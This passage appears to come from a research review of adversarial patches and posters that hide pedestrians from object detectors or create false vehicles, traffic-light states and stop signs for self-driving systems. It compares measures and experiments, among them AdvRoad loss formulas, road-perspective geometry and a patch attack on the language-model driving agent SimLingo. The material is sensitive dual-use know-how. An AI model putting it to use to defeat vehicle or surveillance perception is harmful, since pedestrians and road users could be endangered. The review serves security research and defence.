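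The usual attack success rate (ASR) has the same weakness if it counts a person as hidden whenever no predicted box overlaps their true box by more than the IoU threshold. Cao and colleagues therefore introduced the practical attack success rate (PASR), the share of images in which at least one person's true box overlaps no predicted box. The table compares the measures for patches trained on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. T-SEA is the 2023 attack that Cao and colleagues built on.

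| On-person patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 82.50 | 17.04 | 23.07 |
| Thys and colleagues | 74.70 | 24.37 | 31.56 |
| T-SEA | 53.39 | 32.41 | 26.03 |
| Cao and colleagues | 27.00 | 52.55 | 47.46 |

T-SEA lowered mAP by 29 points more than the random pattern did, but it completely hid someone in only 3% more of the images. The older patch by Thys and colleagues did worse than T-SEA on mAP and ASR but better on PASR. The attack that lowers mAP the most may therefore not be the one that hides people most often.

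Although PASR is strict about boxes, it can overstate an attack's success because it counts a whole image as a success even if only one pedestrian out of five is hidden. This is why a random pattern can score 23%. In a crowd, PASR can also understate success, because a neighbour's box may overlap the true box of someone the detector has missed. Reporting the number of completely missed people alongside PASR would show how many each patch hides.

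TriPatch may be especially prone to the problem with mAP. Its NMS loss averages the following term over pairs of confident boxes:

log(1 + exp(IoU(bᵢ, bⱼ) − τ)) · cᵢ · cⱼ

where c is confidence and τ the NMS threshold. Yan and colleagues expect this loss to make boxes delete one another. But the term grows with overlap, so minimising it pushes boxes apart or lowers their confidence, and NMS keeps boxes that lie apart. The attack could thus scatter several boxes over a person who remains detected. Yan and colleagues measured their digital results only by mAP, so the size of this effect is unknown.

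Published figures for the same method also vary widely. For the attack by Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2, the original paper reports an AP of 25.53, Yan and colleagues report 5.66, and Cao and colleagues report 76.33. All three treat the detector's output on clean images as ground truth. The first two used INRIA, while the third averaged over eight other datasets, mostly street scenes with small pedestrians.

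If one paper reports an mAP of 20 with a patch on the person and another reports 40 with a background patch, the two scores don't show which placement hides people better. False detections of the background patch itself also distort the comparison. A fair comparison needs the same detector and images, a random pattern in each position as a control, and separate counts of missed people and false detections.

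### The two placements point by point

No pedestrian study appears to have compared both placements on the same detector and data. The table shows which differences researchers have measured, though in separate experiments, and which follow from the geometry or the attacker's situation.

| Point | On-person patch | Background patch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | The person's own | Only the surroundings | Definition |
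| Cooperation | The person has to wear or hold the patch | None from the person, but the attacker needs access to the place or the image | Reasoned |
| People affected | Normally one per patch | Possibly several at once | Measured digitally |
| Movement | Moves with the person | Stays in place, so its position relative to the person changes | Reasoned |
| Distance | The patch shrinks along with the person | The effect weakens as the gap in the image grows | Partly measured |
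| Patch size | Larger patches work better | Larger patches work better | Measured separately |
| Errors | Missed people, wrong labels, fragmented boxes | Missed people, wrong labels, false objects on or away from the patch | Measured separately |

Who can use each attack depends largely on whether the person being hidden cooperates. An intruder can carry a patch to evade a camera. An attacker who wants a car to fail to detect a stranger must either place a patch in the background or trick the stranger into wearing one.

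Most of the evidence that one background patch can affect several people comes from digital images, such as the KITTI street scenes on which Saha and colleagues tested a universal corner patch. In the on-person studies above, the researchers pasted a copy of the patch onto every person they wanted to hide.

Movement should affect an on-person patch less, because the patch stays at roughly the same place on the body. A background patch has to work from many positions relative to the person, and training does not guarantee that it will. In *Suppress with a Patch*, shifting a patch trained at a fixed position by a single pixel removed most of its effect.

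Distance can mean how far the camera is from the scene or how far the patch is from the person. Suppose a poster hangs 2 m to one side of a pedestrian, and the camera's image has 50 pixels per metre for objects 20 m away. When the poster and the pedestrian are both 20 m from the camera, the gap between them in the image is 100 pixels. At 5 m it is 400 pixels, about the gap at which the patch tested by Schack and colleagues stopped working. The poster also appears four times as wide at 5 m, which should strengthen it, so we can't tell from geometry alone whether it gets weaker as a car approaches. An on-person patch also gets larger as the car approaches, but it stays within the person's box.

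Background patches may have an advantage over on-person patches when pedestrians are small. Li and colleagues found that small objects were the easiest to hide with faint background patches. Cao and colleagues say that on-person patches become less effective as pedestrians get smaller, but their evidence depends on the measure. With T-SEA patches trained on YOLOv2, average mAP was 31.61 on INRIA and 52.15 on the driving datasets, which suggests that the attack is weaker on street scenes. PASR suggests the opposite, since it rose from 24.51% on INRIA to 35.94% on the driving datasets. This may be because detectors are more likely to miss small people completely, or because images with more people offer more chances of a miss.

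Schack and colleagues tested both kinds of patch in the same indoor scene, but on different detectors. Squares of 7 cm that overlapped the target significantly lowered the confidence scores of most objects, though a tennis racket needed 11 cm. Their standard patch for use anywhere in the scene was a quarter as wide as the image. It was meant to suppress every object at once, so the sizes do not show how large a background patch must be to hide a single object.

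### Roof and ground patches on the same cars

The closest comparison of the two placements on one detector uses cars seen from above. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared a patch on the car's roof with three strips on the ground around it. The strips leave the car untouched, and a driver can park inside the pattern. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* repeated the digital comparison with the same patch designs, again on YOLOv3, and added a two-strip version.

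The first four columns below come from that repeat, where mAP was 56.22 without a patch. The last column gives Du and colleagues' results for printed patches on parked cars, filmed in sunshine on the same street from a height of about 40 m.

| Placement | mAP, random pattern | mAP, tuned | Objectness lost, random | Objectness lost, tuned | Objectness left, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 29.06% | 72.59% | 25% and 29% |
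| Three strips around the car | 27.28 | 7.46 | 20.65% | 85.51% | 43% and 75% |
| Two strips at the sides | 39.65 | 10.85 | 15.66% | 67.43% | – |

The repeat study concludes that the three strips worked best digitally. That is true for objectness, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more. Random patterns also greatly reduced detection. Even random strips around the car halved mAP, perhaps because they were close enough to hide its shadow and edges, which a patch on a distant wall would not do.

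The printed roof patches were clearly stronger than the ground strips, even though the strips covered almost twice the area (1.92 m² against 1.00 m²). The repeat suggests that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb the alignment between car and strips, while a roof patch stays aligned. This explanation is plausible but untested. It is consistent with *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), which recommends roof patches for moving cars and ground patches for parked ones. Pedestrians often move too, but they are smaller than cars and seen from the side, so the result may not carry over to them.

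### Patches right beside the object

A patch next to an object doesn't cover the target but keeps a nearly fixed position relative to it, which is also an advantage of a patch on the person.

*Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested this placement with people. During training, the patch's edge stayed within 25 pixels of the person. The tuned patch lowered a YOLO detector's average confidence by 0.692, while a noise patch of the same size lowered it by less than 0.010. This difference is strong evidence that the tuned pattern caused the drop. The paper argues that a patch has no effect unless it enters an image segment that contains the person. Saha and colleagues' corner patches show that this isn't always true, although patches are probably easier to train when they are close to their target.

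In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed patches directly under traffic lights, where posters often hang. An attacker can't easily cover a traffic light, and its appearance changes with every signal. They mainly aimed to make the detector report a red light as green while keeping its box in place. With white-box access to YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, they trained universal patches two to three times as wide as the light. The loss favored the wrong class label, the correct box position and a smooth patch. It also penalized green pixels, which could otherwise make the detector report a green light on the patch itself.

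The attack changed labels on four datasets, but Pavlitska and colleagues give examples rather than a success rate. On two of them, it also made some lights disappear and created false ones on the patch. When an image contained several lights, the larger ones were easier to attack because their patches were larger.

Tests with a mobile traffic light showed that a change of label can be two separate errors. A printed patch trained without the box term suppressed the red light, and a map of influential pixels showed a strong green response at the top of the patch. The detector had apparently missed the real light and detected a false one. A patch trained with the box term changed the label in digital images, but once printed it only suppressed the red light. A 45 cm patch failed to suppress the red light as the camera moved away, while patches of 60 and 75 cm worked about equally well at every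 distance tested.

Under an overcast sky, 80 cm patches sometimes made a self-driving test car detect a red traffic light as green, but they did not in bright sunshine. The car detected the correct state again when it was within 2 m of the light. Because the car combined detections over time with map data, this recovery does not show how a single detector responds to distance. Where several lights controlled the same lane, attacking one was not enough.

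### How much location matters

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, isolated the effect of location by moving patches without retraining them. They pasted ten existing patches, at three sizes, into 224 × 224 pixel photographs at every second pixel position. For each position, they recorded the class predicted by the image classifier ResNet-50 and its confidence. The resulting dataset, PatchMap, contains more than 100 million predictions.

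A 50 × 50 pixel patch, about 5% of the image, changed a correct label in 39% of images when placed at random and in 84% when placed at the best position for each image. Even a 10 × 10 pixel patch, about 0.2% of the image, succeeded in at least one position in 69% of images. The best-position figures are generous to the attacker, who gets thousands of attempts per image and needs only one to succeed.

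Kimhi and colleagues also tested a simple placement method, covering the part of the object that a separate segmentation network recognised most confidently. This raised the success rate of the larger patch on ResNet-50 from 39% with random placement to 46%. In their table, the gains for patches of this size range from 3 to 7 percentage points across models and patterns, less than the average of 8 they state in the text.

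The result suggests that patches work better on the object than beside it, but some of the gain may come from covering the object. Testing a plain patch in the same positions would have shown how much. PatchMap also tests only classifiers. With a detector, the best position for hiding one pedestrian may do little to hide another across the street.

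## Printed patches and road posters tested with cameras

A printer alters a patch's colours, and a camera blurs and shrinks the patch before it reaches the detector. In most of the successes that researchers have measured with cameras, the detector finds a false object on the patch itself. The evidence that a printed patch can hide something elsewhere in the scene comes mainly from demonstrations without counts, and one large outdoor trial failed completely.

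### Early demonstrations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tried a creation attack alongside their main work on hiding stop signs. They stuck several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 m). YOLOv2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video.

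Eykholt and colleagues used a loss that first raised a box's objectness to 0.2 and then raised its score for "stop sign". YOLOv2 kept any box whose two scores multiplied to more than 0.1, so at an objectness of 0.2, a stop-sign score just above 0.5 was enough. A system with a stricter threshold would probably have reported fewer false signs. Each frame also had several chances to count as a success because several stickers were in view. The results varied with sticker size, surroundings and camera movement, which Eykholt and colleagues attribute to training with fewer random transformations than in their main attack.

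The main attack, which used prints on a real stop sign, worked better in a controlled room than outdoors. A full-size poster hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. It hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, which was not used to train the attack, in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors.

Lee and Kolter gave what they believed was the first camera demonstration of a patch that hides objects without touching them. They printed their suppression patch on ordinary paper and filmed it with a webcam in natural light while YOLOv3 ran live. The detector missed objects elsewhere in the picture, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. When the patch was at the side, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed against the most confident detections. Lee and Kolter give no counts, so the demonstration shows that the effect can survive printing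 and filming, but not how often it does. They also don't compare the patch with a blank sheet.

### A failed trial in the desert

Patches made with Lee and Kolter's method failed in a larger outdoor trial. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) placed prints on a Jeep and on the ground along its route in the California desert. The main prints were 4 feet (1.2 m) wide. A drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m), with and without patches in view. The targets were four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of them fine-tuned on overhead images. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, either by creating false objects or by hiding the Jeep.

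They then looked for the cause. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage worked. Some of the prints also worked when photographed close up with a phone. The detector reported many false objects on them, but none on a plain white wall. It also reported no false objects in a phone photograph of the whole Jeep with several prints attached. Printing alone had therefore not destroyed the pattern, so distance and lighting are likely causes.

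Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main cause was scale. One version of the detector was trained on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. A patch 160 pixels wide in such an image spans 48 m, about ten times the length of a car, but the printed patch fitted on the Jeep's roof. The patches were also extremely sensitive to size. In a digital example, resizing either the patch or the background to 89.5% removed the effect.

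This is weak evidence against background patches in general. Hartnett and colleagues trained seven of the eight patches without the random changes used in expectation over transformation (EoT). They trained the eighth at random sizes from half to double the original, but it also failed. The detectors were also poorly suited to the desert, and the satellite version had an mAP of only 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on its own test images. Hartnett and colleagues say they are not claiming that every physical attack on overhead detectors would fail.

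In their digital tests, the kind of error depended on the detector and the patch. On a detector trained to find one type of military vehicle, the smaller patch lowered mAP from 0.71 to 0.14, but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still found nearly all the vehicles, so most of the loss must have come from false detections. On a detector trained on cars seen from aircraft, the larger patch caused misses, lowering recall from 0.62 to 0.01. An untuned patch of the same size lowered it to 0.38.

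*SABER* (2025) describes a later demonstration that includes the control the webcam test lacked. It attacked a 3D detector of the kind a self-driving car needs, which estimates each object's position and size in metres and the direction it faces. The detector worked normally when a plain grey cylinder stood beside a vehicle. A cylinder with a tuned surface, in the same position, disrupted the prediction for the vehicle and in one example clearly shifted its box. This supports the idea that a nearby object can interfere with detection without touching the object being detected. However, this was a proof of concept with a solid object, and a shifted box is a milder error than a missing one.

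### APRICOT: 60 patches photographed by volunteers

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested printed creation patches under much less controlled conditions. They made 60 patches to attack Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet (another one-stage detector). For each detector, they made a round and a square patch for each of ten COCO classes: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. They trained the patches with EoT, using every rotation and a wide range of sizes, and printed them 10 inches (25 cm) across on matte card.

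In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers photographed the patches with their phones. Each volunteer received three patches at random and took them to at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, varying the distance and angle. They took 1,011 photographs, 10 to 42 of each patch. About a quarter show a card that was not lying flat.

An attack counted as a success only if the detector reported a false object on the patch itself. The detection needed a confidence above 0.3 and a box that overlapped the patch with an IoU of at least 0.1 and was no more than twice the patch's size. The size limit prevents a real object behind the patch, such as a bench, from counting as a success. A targeted success requires the false object to have the class that the patch was made to imitate, while an untargeted success allows any class.

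For comparison, Braunegg and colleagues pasted each patch digitally into 15 COCO images. The table shows how often patches worked against the detector they were made for.

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, photographed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

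All the rates fell sharply in the photographs. Kotuliak and colleagues' printed logos did far better, but the researchers chose the camera positions in that test.

Patches did not always work best on the detector they were made for. Those made for SSD produced their target class in 14% of photographs on Faster R-CNN but only 6% on SSD itself. Patches made for Faster R-CNN worked on RetinaNet in 37% of digital images but only 5% of photographs.

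### How much of the drop comes from patch size

The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones typically filled about 2%. Braunegg and colleagues call a patch small if it fills less than 10% of the image. By that definition, 333 of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches contain a small patch, compared with 100 of the 300 digital images.

Their results by size make it possible to correct for this. For Faster R-CNN, the targeted rate in digital images was 7% for small patches, 64% for medium ones and 83% for large ones. The photographs show 333 small, nine medium and two large patches. If the digital rates held for this mix, the overall rate would be

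(333 × 7% + 9 × 64% + 2 × 83%) / 344 = 9%.

The same calculation for all three detectors gives the fourth column below.

| Detector | Small patches, digital | Small patches, photographed | All digital patches, adjusted for size | All photographed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 7% | 15% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD | 3% | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 5% | 1% | 8% | 3% |

After adjusting for patch size, the photographed patches did better than the digital ones on Faster R-CNN, equally well on SSD and worse on RetinaNet. Most of the overall drop therefore comes from smaller patches rather than damage from printing and photography. The adjustment is rough because the small category is broad and the photographs include few medium or large patches. The low rates still matter in practice, since a card 25 cm wide takes up little of the picture unless the camera is close.

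The effect of angle is less certain. The targeted success rate on Faster R-CNN was 21% when the camera faced the patch and 16% at moderate angles. Braunegg and colleagues also report that severely angled patches caused the most untargeted detections, but that group includes only nine photographs of Faster R-CNN patches and even fewer of patches for the other detectors.

Other studies disagree on how well digital tests predict results with real patches. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested ten printed posters, designed to hide the person holding them, in photographs taken at 15 locations. The posters were less effective than in digital tests, but those that did well digitally tended to do well in the photographs. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark designed to be more realistic than earlier digital tests, found that synthetic results were not a reliable guide. Existing attacks succeeded close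 to 100% of the time on simpler benchmarks but failed on most of REAP's images. REAP's detectors included the transformer DINO.

### Kites, doughnuts and the missing control

The untargeted rates in APRICOT overstate what the patches achieved, because detectors often gave them labels that fit their shape and colours, whatever class the attacker had chosen. In the digital tests, detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. In the photographs, they also labelled round patches as umbrellas, frisbees and sports balls, and square ones as televisions, handbags and books. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that the kite label was common because kites share the patches' bright colours.

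A brightly coloured card with no tuned pattern might therefore produce some of the same detections. Braunegg and colleagues did not report results for such a card, so the share of untargeted successes caused by the tuning is unknown. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* shows one way to test this. Its controls included a white poster and a tuned poster held upside down, which has the same colours and texture as the upright one.

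The class of the false object also matters. On Faster R-CNN, 43% of the photographed patches produced a false object, but only 17% produced the intended one. An attacker who wants a car to react to a false pedestrian gains little if the detector reports a kite. Targeted rates are therefore the better measure of a creation attack. They still need a control, because some patches contain shapes that resemble their target. One patch made to imitate an apple has apple-like patterns, and an ordinary picture of an apple might work too.

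### The patches that targeted "person"

Six of the 60 patches targeted the class "person", one round and one square for each detector. Braunegg and colleagues show examples but give no success rate for any individual class. The overall rates can't be used instead, since a detector may mistake a card for an apple more or less readily than for a person. Person patches may work less well because the results suggest that a patch's shape influences the label it gets, and a standing person is tall and narrow, not round or square.

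The annotations in *APRICOT*, a dataset created by the research organisation MITRE, include each patch's target class, so the rate for "person" could be calculated by running the detectors on the photographs. The result would be imprecise because, at an average of 17 photographs per patch, there should be only about 100 photographs of person patches, or 34 for each detector. If Faster R-CNN's overall rate of 17% applied, it would produce only about six false detections of people.

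### Posters on the road

A poster on the road can be far larger than the APRICOT cards. Researchers have tested such posters on camera-only 3D detectors that convert images into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map seen from above.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack against Vision-based BEV Space 3D Object Detection*, trained a single poster that made these detectors report a non-existent object in many different scenes. The poster, later called AdvPoster, looks like meaningless graffiti. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, then introduced AdvRoad, which produces posters that look like ordinary road surface, and they argue that drivers are less likely to notice them. The false object in the AdvRoad experiments is a vehicle, not a pedestrian.

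The training objective is

max over δ of Σₓ Σₜ log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

where δ is the poster, x a street image and t the poster's position on the road. R is the image with the poster drawn into it, and y* is the false label, a vehicle at the poster's position. The sums over images and positions make this a form of EoT. A car sees the poster from constantly changing distances, and an object that appears in only one or two frames may be dismissed as noise.

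During training, Wang and colleagues covered the real objects in each image and removed them from the labels, leaving the false vehicle as the only entry. DPatch also used a single-entry label but left the real objects visible, so the label contradicted the image. Covering the objects removes this contradiction and keeps their part of the loss from diluting the gradient for the poster.

### Drawing a flat poster in perspective

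To draw the poster realistically, the method has to work out where each part of it would appear to the camera. A matrix M, which describes the camera's position and optics, converts a point (x, y, z) in space into image coordinates u and v and a depth d:

(u·d, v·d, d, 1)ᵀ = M · (x, y, z, 1)ᵀ

Applying this to the poster's four corners gives its outline in the image. The method then works backwards from each pixel inside the outline to the matching point on the poster. A pixel could show any point along a line of sight, but the poster lies flat on the road, so its height is known and only one point on the line has that height. The pixel's colour is a blend of the poster colours around this point, so the gradient can pass back through the blend to the poster.

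Perspective strongly affects how a road poster appears to a camera. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.5 m above a level road and points straight ahead, a point on the road D metres away appears 1,500 / D pixels below the horizon. A pixel 150 pixels below the horizon therefore shows the road 10 m away.

| Poster, 2 m wide and 4 m long | Height in image | Width, near edge | Width, far edge | Area in image |
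|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 to 11 m away | 78 pixels | 286 pixels | 182 pixels | about 18,200 pixels |
| From 20 to 24 m away | 12.5 pixels | 100 pixels | 83 pixels | about 1,150 pixels |

At the greater distance, the poster covers about one sixteenth of the area it covers at the shorter distance. A poster on a wall facing the camera would lose less area, because its height would shrink only in proportion to distance.

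In AdvRoad's tests on KITTI street scenes, the posters worked best at 9 to 10 m from the car. Farther away, they covered too few pixels, and at shorter distances, part of the poster could be outside the camera's view.

### Generating posters that look like road

AdvPoster comes from changing pixel values directly, which gives no control over its appearance. AdvRoad instead uses a generator, which turns a list of random numbers n into a poster. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these posters from more than 2,000 real pieces of road photographed by drone. The generator's loss is

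L_G = L_cls + λ · L_obj

where L_cls is low when the discriminator takes the poster for real road, and L_obj is low when the detector reports the false vehicle. The weight λ balances appearance against strength and was 0.1 in the experiments.

A second stage fits the poster to a particular scene. It holds the generator fixed and adjusts the numbers in n over 30 gradient steps, keeping them close to their starting values so that the poster still looks like road. Kotuliak and colleagues found their logos in much the same way.

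The attack is stronger when the posters don't have to look natural. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator on L_obj alone, the success rate on one detector rose from 62.6% to 80.3%, but the posters had unnatural patterns and all looked alike. They also compared how much AdvRoad and AdvPoster changed the scene using LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images are. AdvRoad changed the scene less, but LPIPS does not measure whether a driver would notice either poster.

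### Digital results beside their controls

Wang and colleagues tested AdvRoad on six detectors, using street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. For each detector, they made 2,000 attempts with 2 × 4 m posters placed 7 to 10 m in front of or behind the car. The attack success rate (ASR) below is the share of attempts in which the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. R50, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, extract image features.

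| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Picture of a real vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvPoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, R50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D, R50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer, R50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 83.9% |

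The controls are more informative than those in APRICOT. The first checks the same spots without a poster, and its low rates show that detections of real vehicles were rarely counted as successes. The random-pattern control shows that an arbitrary poster on the road usually has little effect.

The hardest control to beat is a picture of a real vehicle. It contains no tuned pattern, yet it fooled BEVDet with R50 in 30.4% of attempts. On BEVDet4D with R50, AdvRoad did only four percentage points better than the picture. AdvRoad's advantage over an ordinary photograph therefore depends heavily on the detector, although a photograph of a car is easier for a driver to spot.

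AdvRoad's results also depend on fitting the poster to each scene. When Wang and colleagues skipped the second stage and used random posters from the generator, the attack success rate on BEVDet with R50 fell from 62.6% to 23.4%, lower than for the vehicle picture. In this respect AdvRoad is closer to a per-image patch than to a universal one. AdvPoster is universal and was much stronger on all six detectors.

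The measure is also lenient, because it counts any detection with a confidence above 0.1 and its 2 m distance limit reaches the ends of a 4 m poster. With a 0.5 m limit, AdvRoad's ASR on BEVDet with R50 was 23.3%. The rate within 2 m rose from 31.3% with a 1.5 × 3 m poster to 67.6% with a 2 × 5 m poster.

Posters made for one detector often did poorly on another. For this test, Wang and colleagues generated 500 posters without the second stage and kept the ten that worked best on the original detector. Posters made on BEVDet with Swin reached 25.5% on BEVDet4D with Swin, but only 10.5% on BEVDet4D with R50. Posters made on BEVFormer and tested on the BEVDet family had the lowest rate, 2.4%.

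### Printed road posters in front of a camera

For the camera tests, Wang and colleagues built their own platform with one forward-facing camera. A 3D detector depends on the properties of its camera, so they trained a new detector for theirs, using a laser scanner only to label the training data. They then trained a generator, selected a poster and printed it on inexpensive banner fabric.

| Condition | Successes | ASR |
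|---|---|---|
| Sunlit road | 170 of 344 | 49.4% |
| Shaded road | 78 of 276 | 28.3% |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 of 256 | 40.2% |
| Partly covered poster | 92 of 210 | 43.8% |
| Indoors | 57 of 292 | 19.5% |

A printed poster can fairly often make a detector report a vehicle that isn't there, at least if the poster was made for that detector. Wang and colleagues found that wrinkling or partly covering the poster usually only shifted the false object, which suggests that the effective pattern is spread over the whole poster.

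Lighting and colour mattered more. The success rate in shade was little more than half that in sunlight. AdvRoad's posters are harder for a driver to notice than AdvPoster's, but their subdued colours need accurate printing, while AdvPoster's vivid colours tolerate more distortion. Wang and colleagues did not test the posters in rain or darkness, but expect both kinds to perform poorly in those conditions.

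The camera results include no control runs, either without a poster or with a picture of a vehicle. The digital tests suggest that false vehicle detections would be rare on an empty road, but the camera tests used a different detector. If the attempts are frames from the same videos, there were fewer independent trials than attempts. The tests measured only the detector's output, not how a car would react.

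These results also do not show that a road poster could create a false pedestrian. A 2 × 4 m poster has roughly the footprint of a car, whereas a standing pedestrian occupies well under a square metre. A poster larger than a pedestrian's footprint might still work, but its pattern would have to make the detector report an object much smaller than the poster.

### No camera test of false pedestrians found

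A limited literature search found no camera test that reports how often a printed background patch creates a false pedestrian. In recent camera tests with pedestrians, Cao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues instead put patches on people to hide them from detectors.

The closest evidence for false detections of people comes from digital images. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) introduced a creation attack that combines two patterns, one for short distances and one for long ones. Across its tests of both hiding and creation attacks at distances from 1 to 25 m, the highest success rate was 92.4%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* later reproduced the creation attack with "person" as the target, training the patch on YOLOv2. It placed patches 30 to 80 pixels wide at random positions in photographs without people, so a higher AP for "person" meant a more successful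 attack.

| Detector | AP for "person" on the patches |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 35.43 |
| YOLOv3 | 23.36 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.93 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.59 |
| SSD | 2.99 |
| Mask R-CNN | 1.78 |

The patch caused the detector it was made for to report people who weren't there, and did the same less often with later YOLO versions. It had almost no effect on SSD or Mask R-CNN (a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects). These patches were never printed or captured with a camera, and AP does not measure the number of false detections.

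## Effects on whole driving and video systems

Before a self-driving car brakes in response to a detector's boxes, a tracker links them from frame to frame, other sensors may confirm or contradict the camera, and a planner decides whether an object requires any action. These stages can compensate for a brief error, so a patch that fools a detector in a test may have no effect on the car. An attacker can also cause harm by creating so many false boxes that the system reacts too late.

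### How a system absorbs a wrong detection

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical tracker, which predicts where each known object will be in the next frame and matches new detections to those predictions. A detection that matches nothing starts a new track, and a track ends only when the detector has not detected its object for a set number of frames. If the camera records 30 frames per second and the limit is 30 frames, the tracker keeps a pedestrian whom a patch hides for ten frames. The 2.3-second miss that Cao and colleagues measured with a patch on a pedestrian's chest would exceed this one-second limit. Designers can also require a new object to appear in several consecutive frames before the car reacts, which filters out false pedestrians that appear only briefly.

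Gu and colleagues cite a finding that an attack may need a success rate above 98% against the detector before the tracker's output changes. A poster seen from a moving car is unlikely to reach that rate, because its size, angle and distance from the pedestrian in the image keep changing. A fixed surveillance camera is probably an easier target, because the poster always covers the same pixels. Its effect could last as long as a person stays in the affected part of the picture.

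Some cars keep a detection in memory for much longer than a tracker does. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed road signs to four commercial cars for one to three seconds, hid the signs for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the cars past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored.

Such memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one, because a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while a creation attack has to succeed only once. If there are ten such moments and the attack's success at each is independent, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign in 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). One that works 10% of the time creates a false sign in 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some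 attacks fell from about 50% to 90% by the usual measures to 6.6% or less when the memory was taken into account. Memory probably helps creation attacks less when the false object is a pedestrian, because a car can't assume that a person will still be in the same place a minute later.

Other sensors can also correct the camera. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it registers a poster as a flat surface regardless of what the detector reports. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that gets around this by adding a synthetic pedestrian to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. In one example, the combined system reported the false pedestrian with a score of 0.59. The average score was 0.56 for false pedestrians and 0.75 for false vehicles.

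A printed patch can make the camera report a false pedestrian, but it does not affect the lidar. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle will therefore ignore the false pedestrian, while one that brakes when either does will brake for it. Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle also protects a real pedestrian whom a patch hides from the camera, since the lidar still detects something in the road.

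Finally, the planner might not act on a detection. For *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) needed a driving agent that stopped for stop signs and drove on when there were none. They tried 27 high-performing agents for the CARLA simulator and found only one that did both. They suspect that the competition the agents were built for penalises running a stop sign too lightly. A convincing false stop sign might therefore have had little effect on many of the other agents.

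### Patches on pedestrians who keep pace with the car

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues targeted SimLingo, a driving agent that uses a language model to describe the camera image in text and then turn the text into driving commands. The attack was meant to make SimLingo report a stop sign that did not exist. They started with a picture of a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and general shape, and tuned its pixels on a different model, YOLOv5, using expectation over transformation. A second loss kept the picture looking like a flower. On YOLOv5, the tuned flower had a success rate of 32.57%, compared with 0.66% for the plain one.

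They then removed the stop sign from a simulated junction and put pedestrians with printed T-shirts on the pavement. In some runs, one pedestrian wore the whole pattern. In others, two each wore half, with one slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up in the camera's view. The pedestrians either stood still or walked at roughly the car's speed, stopping before the road. A run counted as a success only if the car came to a full stop because the agent reported a stop sign.

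| Pedestrians | T-shirts | Stop-sign reports per run | Pedestrian reports per run | Successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0 | 0.4 | – |
| One, standing | Plain | 10.1 | 4.6 | 0 |
| One, standing | Flower | 19.2 | 3.3 | 0 |
| One, standing | Tuned flower | 18.2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| One, walking | Plain | 7.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| One, walking | Flower | 14.4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| One, walking | Tuned flower | 11.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
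| Two, standing | Plain | 21.8 | 17.1 | 0 |
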